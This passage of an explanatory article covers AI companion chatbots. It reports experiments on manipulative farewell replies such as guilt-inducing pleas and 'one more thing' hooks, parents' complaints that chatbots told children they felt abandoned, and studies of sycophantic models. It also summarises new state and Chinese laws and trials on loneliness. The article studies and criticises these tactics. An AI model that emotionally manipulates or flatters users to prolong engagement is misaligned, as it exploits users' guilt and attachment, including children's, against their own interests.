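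### Which messages cost the company something

If clinging annoyed people enough, companies would have a commercial reason to stop it. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange with a companion from a fictional company. Participants rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these ratings with the results from the Jessie experiment.

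| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The needy and coercive messages made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" hook had no significant effect on any of these, even though participants recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that considered only its own metrics would therefore drop the needy and coercive messages and keep the hook.

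These participants were reacting to a few lines on a screen, from an app they had not chosen. But some participants in the Jessie experiment complained on Reddit unprompted. They called the companion "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an abusive former partner.

### From a delayed goodbye to isolation

The experiments measured seconds, messages and words, but not contact with other people. The delays are too short to displace much of that contact. If a user said goodbye once a day and the hook added 82 seconds every time, the total would be a little over eight hours a year. The true figure would be much smaller for most users, because the hook appeared in only about 6% of the commercial apps' replies and most conversations contain no goodbye.

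More worryingly, such messages may change how people feel about leaving. Someone told every evening that their companion will be lonely without them may start to feel responsible for it, and may cut short a dinner or turn down an invitation. This would work through guilt, which played no measurable part in the Jessie experiment. The researchers had expected that result, because guilt usually depends on closeness and 15 minutes is too short to become very close. About half of Replika's users consider their relationship with their companion romantic, according to earlier research by De Freitas, and we can't tell from the experiments how those people respond to "I need you".

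Clingy messages could also reduce isolation. If they make people want to quit the app, as the ratings suggest, some will quit and may then have more time for their friends. Only a longer trial comparing clingy companions with ones that let users leave without protest could show which effect is larger. It would need to study teenagers separately, because all the participants in these experiments were adults.

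Parents have reported that chatbots send such messages to children. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies and listed parents' complaints, including some that chatbots had told children they were real people who felt abandoned, to get the children to stay longer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's safety, repeats these complaints. The parents' accounts don't show how often this happens.

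### What the law forbids

Since January 2026, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. It also requires a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. But Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, finds nothing in the law that restricts how a chatbot may try to prolong a conversation.

Washington State and Oregon have passed laws on these messages that take effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account, and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, which is close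 to what Arizona accuses ChatGPT of doing. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule against answering a minor's goodbye with messages meant to arouse guilt or sympathy. People who suffer a loss or injury because the Oregon law was broken can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

Washington's rule on goodbyes applies to what the chatbot simulates, so it shouldn't matter whether a programmer wrote the plea to stay or the model learned it in training. A separate clause covers outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The word "designed" could make that clause much harder to enforce, because a state might have to prove what the company intended.

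Both laws also fit pleading better than the curiosity hook. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is plainly simulated distress, while "I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress and arouses no guilt. A court might extend Washington's list of techniques to the hook, because the list is not exhaustive and also mentions statements designed to discourage breaks. Oregon's law would be harder to extend. The hook was the most effective tactic in the experiments, but these laws cover it least clearly. Neither state's rules on engagement tactics protect adults.

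California returned to the subject with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The late-June version of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and required operators to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needed to return often. A time limit has the advantage of ending the conversation regardless of what the chatbot says, so nobody needs to decide which messages are manipulative.

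New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026 and also due to take effect in January, prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that these include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The ban on suggesting emotions probably covers farewells in which a companion says it will be lonely or expresses a similar need. Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, warned that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined.

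China has the broadest rule on leaving. Since 15 July 2026, providers of companion services have had to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rule protects adults as well as children and applies regardless of the emotion in the app's message, so it appears to cover "one more thing" as well as "I need you". The regulations also forbid designing services to replace real social interaction. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct a problem, run up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation endangers someone's life and causes harm. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down.

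## Whether presenting a chatbot as a friend reduces human contact

Because companion apps present themselves as friends or partners, they can plead with users who try to leave. *Relationship framing* means presenting a chatbot this way, in marketing or in what the chatbot says about itself. Critics object to the framing even when the chatbot politely lets users leave, because they expect a program sold as a friend to replace real friends.

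General assistants raise the same worry because they have become friendlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-building behavior, such as expressing emotion or claiming personal experience. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The paper also reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of those people had used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

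### The case against calling a chatbot a friend

One objection is that friends support each other, whereas a chatbot may offer its users plenty of support but they "never have the chance to give something back", the researcher R.-N. Li said in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li's team at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterward. The chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC Psychology.

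Julian De Freitas, the first author of the farewell study, has reservations about this result. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also help someone make other friends. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot was a poor substitute for a new acquaintance, but not that the lack of give and take was the reason.

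De Freitas also thinks that users of companion apps may feel they give something back. The companions talk about their own troubles, which appeals to people's motivation to comfort anyone who seems distressed. Someone who cares for a companion in this way may have less care left for other people. If this is right, users who feel responsible for their companion should withdraw from people more than those who only seek comfort from it, but this prediction is still unconfirmed.

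Another objection is that users who get used to a companion's constant availability and tailored replies may come to find human relationships effortful and unrewarding, as *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by varying how much a model flattered users. Its five studies had 3,075 participants and included a three-week study of a representative sample of Americans. Over the three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic model became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the model as from close friends and family.

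When participants could choose among styles of reply, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, which supports the view that users want flattery. But people who are less satisfied with their relationships may still have as much contact with others, since many people complain about relatives they see regularly.

The commercial objection to calling a chatbot a "friend" is that the word makes customer retention look like loyalty. De Freitas notes that companion apps typically earn money from engagement, so their makers have a reason to give a companion needs that the user feels obliged to meet. Users who leave then lose a source of comfort and abandon something that appears to need help. De Freitas proposes keeping the steady support and removing the simulated distress and guilt, without trying to prevent attachment, which can do people good.

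### The case for companions

Many users themselves call their chatbot a friend or partner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbots in their own words. Banning such words in advertising would probably not change how these people see their chatbots.

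The product still influences the words people choose. Character.AI offers characters written as friends and lovers, and in an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier model shifted people's view of it by 14 points out of 100 from "tool" toward "friend". Attachment also varies by product. De Freitas cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they rated.

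Defenders also argue that some people have few others to turn to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes AI friends can provide companionship for people who feel alone more than they would like, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which De Freitas also cites, 30 volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Such accounts can't show what would have happened without the app, but for a person in that position, it may not matter that a chatbot is worse than a good friend.

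The Character.AI survey offers less support for this defense. People with few close contacts had lower well-being, and using a chatbot for company did not noticeably narrow the gap.

The best evidence for AI companions comes from experiments on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube or doing nothing. This seems to be mainly because participants felt heard. Over a week of daily use, sessions continued to bring relief, but the relief did not build up, and De Freitas's later paper describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable".

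### Why surveys can't settle the matter

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a link between using them for company and lower well-being is hard to interpret. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI mainly for company reported lower well-being than other users (a regression coefficient of −0.48), though intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. People with smaller social circles were also more likely to use Character.AI for company. A survey taken once can't show that loneliness got worse, but when the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Stanford's own account of it was headlined *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

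The same group's *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year. Those who were more involved with chatbots by then spent less time with other people in person, a modest link of −0.17 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about time with people in the first survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took the second survey, and the most intensive users were less likely to take it.

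Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn had better data on whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

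### What the randomized trials found

Assigning people to groups at random should spread lonely people evenly among them. Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varying ChatGPT's voice and the topic of conversation. Kirk's team varied how far a model behaved as if it were seeking a relationship. Two newer trials changed whether or how people used AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked people to start having personal conversations with AI, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular users to stop using AI.

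| Trial | People and length | What differed between groups | Result for human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | No significant effect of any assigned condition |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | How far the model sought a relationship | No significant effect on a score combining loneliness and social connectedness |
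| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 4 weeks | Daily personal conversations with AI, or usual habits | More dinners alone and less time with friends and family |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI, or one day | More in-person interaction without AI |

Florida cites the MIT and OpenAI trial against OpenAI. The trial's finding about heavier users is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot. An early analysis suggested that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but Fang and colleagues reported in a later abstract that they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Socializing fell slightly across the whole trial, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

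The trial by Kirk's team is the most direct test of relationship framing. The researchers made a model's replies warmer or colder by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity or subtracting it. This produced five versions of the model, ranging from formal and distant to emotional and self-disclosing. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

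The friendlier versions created more attachment than the colder ones. On 100-point scales, they left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and almost 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. Moderately friendly models had the strongest effects, while the most effusive version put people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of friendliness with the strongest effects.

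Yet people's social health hardly differed between the friendly and cold versions. The gap was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. A few minutes a day with a friendly model therefore did people's social lives little or no more harm than a few minutes with a cold one. But everyone in the trial talked to AI, so the trial could not detect harm that both kinds of model do equally. It also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

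Some participants might have been heading that way. In the first session, people rated the friendly models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but they had grown sadder about conversations ending. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the team estimates that friendly models produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them. Training on approval is therefore risky, because ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a friendly model a month later.

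Unlike the MIT and British trials, the French trial included a randomly assigned group that carried on as usual. Participants assigned to use AI could choose any tool but had to hold at least one personal conversation a day. Fréget and colleagues found that they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. The trial was large enough that even very small changes can be statistically significant, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their importance.

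The cause is less clear. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Fréget's suggestion that some conversations "may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, part of the harm may come from dwelling on personal matters every day, which the comparison group was not asked to do. The British trial gives this some support, because people who discussed emotional topics with AI for a month ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

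Zhao's team instead had participants stop using AI, some for two weeks and others for one day. They blocked AI services with a browser extension and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. In-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. Total time spent socializing was not significantly higher on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Two weeks after the trial ended, the group that had gone longer without AI was still less lonely.

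These participants mostly did not treat ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it most often for productivity. During the two weeks, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This suggests that some of the loss of human contact is unrelated to presenting the chatbot as a friend. OpenAI told the states that teenagers mainly use ChatGPT for learning and practical tasks. The trial did not test teenagers, but it weakens that reply because it shows that practical use can also displace contact.

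Participants in the trial knew they were giving up AI and reported their own social contact, so their expectations may have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Of those who went two weeks without AI, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

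### How relief and loss can both be true

The experiments that favor companions and the trials that found harm used different comparisons. De Freitas's team compared about 15 minutes with a companion to other short activities done alone, such as watching videos. The French team compared a month of AI conversations to a month of ordinary life, which includes other people. A companion can therefore be better company than a video and still be a poor substitute for time with a friend.

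Short-term relief from loneliness could contribute to the loss of human contact, because loneliness is one reason people call each other. Suppose a man feels lonely one evening, talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour and feels better. He then has little reason to phone his sister, but he is lonely again the next evening. If he repeats this every evening for a month, his sister may stop expecting his call.

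The relief may also fade if it depends on feeling heard, because people in the British trial felt less understood by the AI each week, whichever version they had. Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot lacks the "sense of being known by another person".

Companion chatbots do not always reduce human contact, though. De Freitas cites a 21-day trial of 183 people in which daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, compared with playing word games. In a six-week trial that De Freitas helped to run, students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. The effect may therefore depend on the companion's purpose and the user's circumstances. Nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot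 program that reported a decline in loneliness. An older person who rarely has visitors gives up little human contact by talking to a chatbot in the evening, while a new university student might otherwise have spent that time making a friend.
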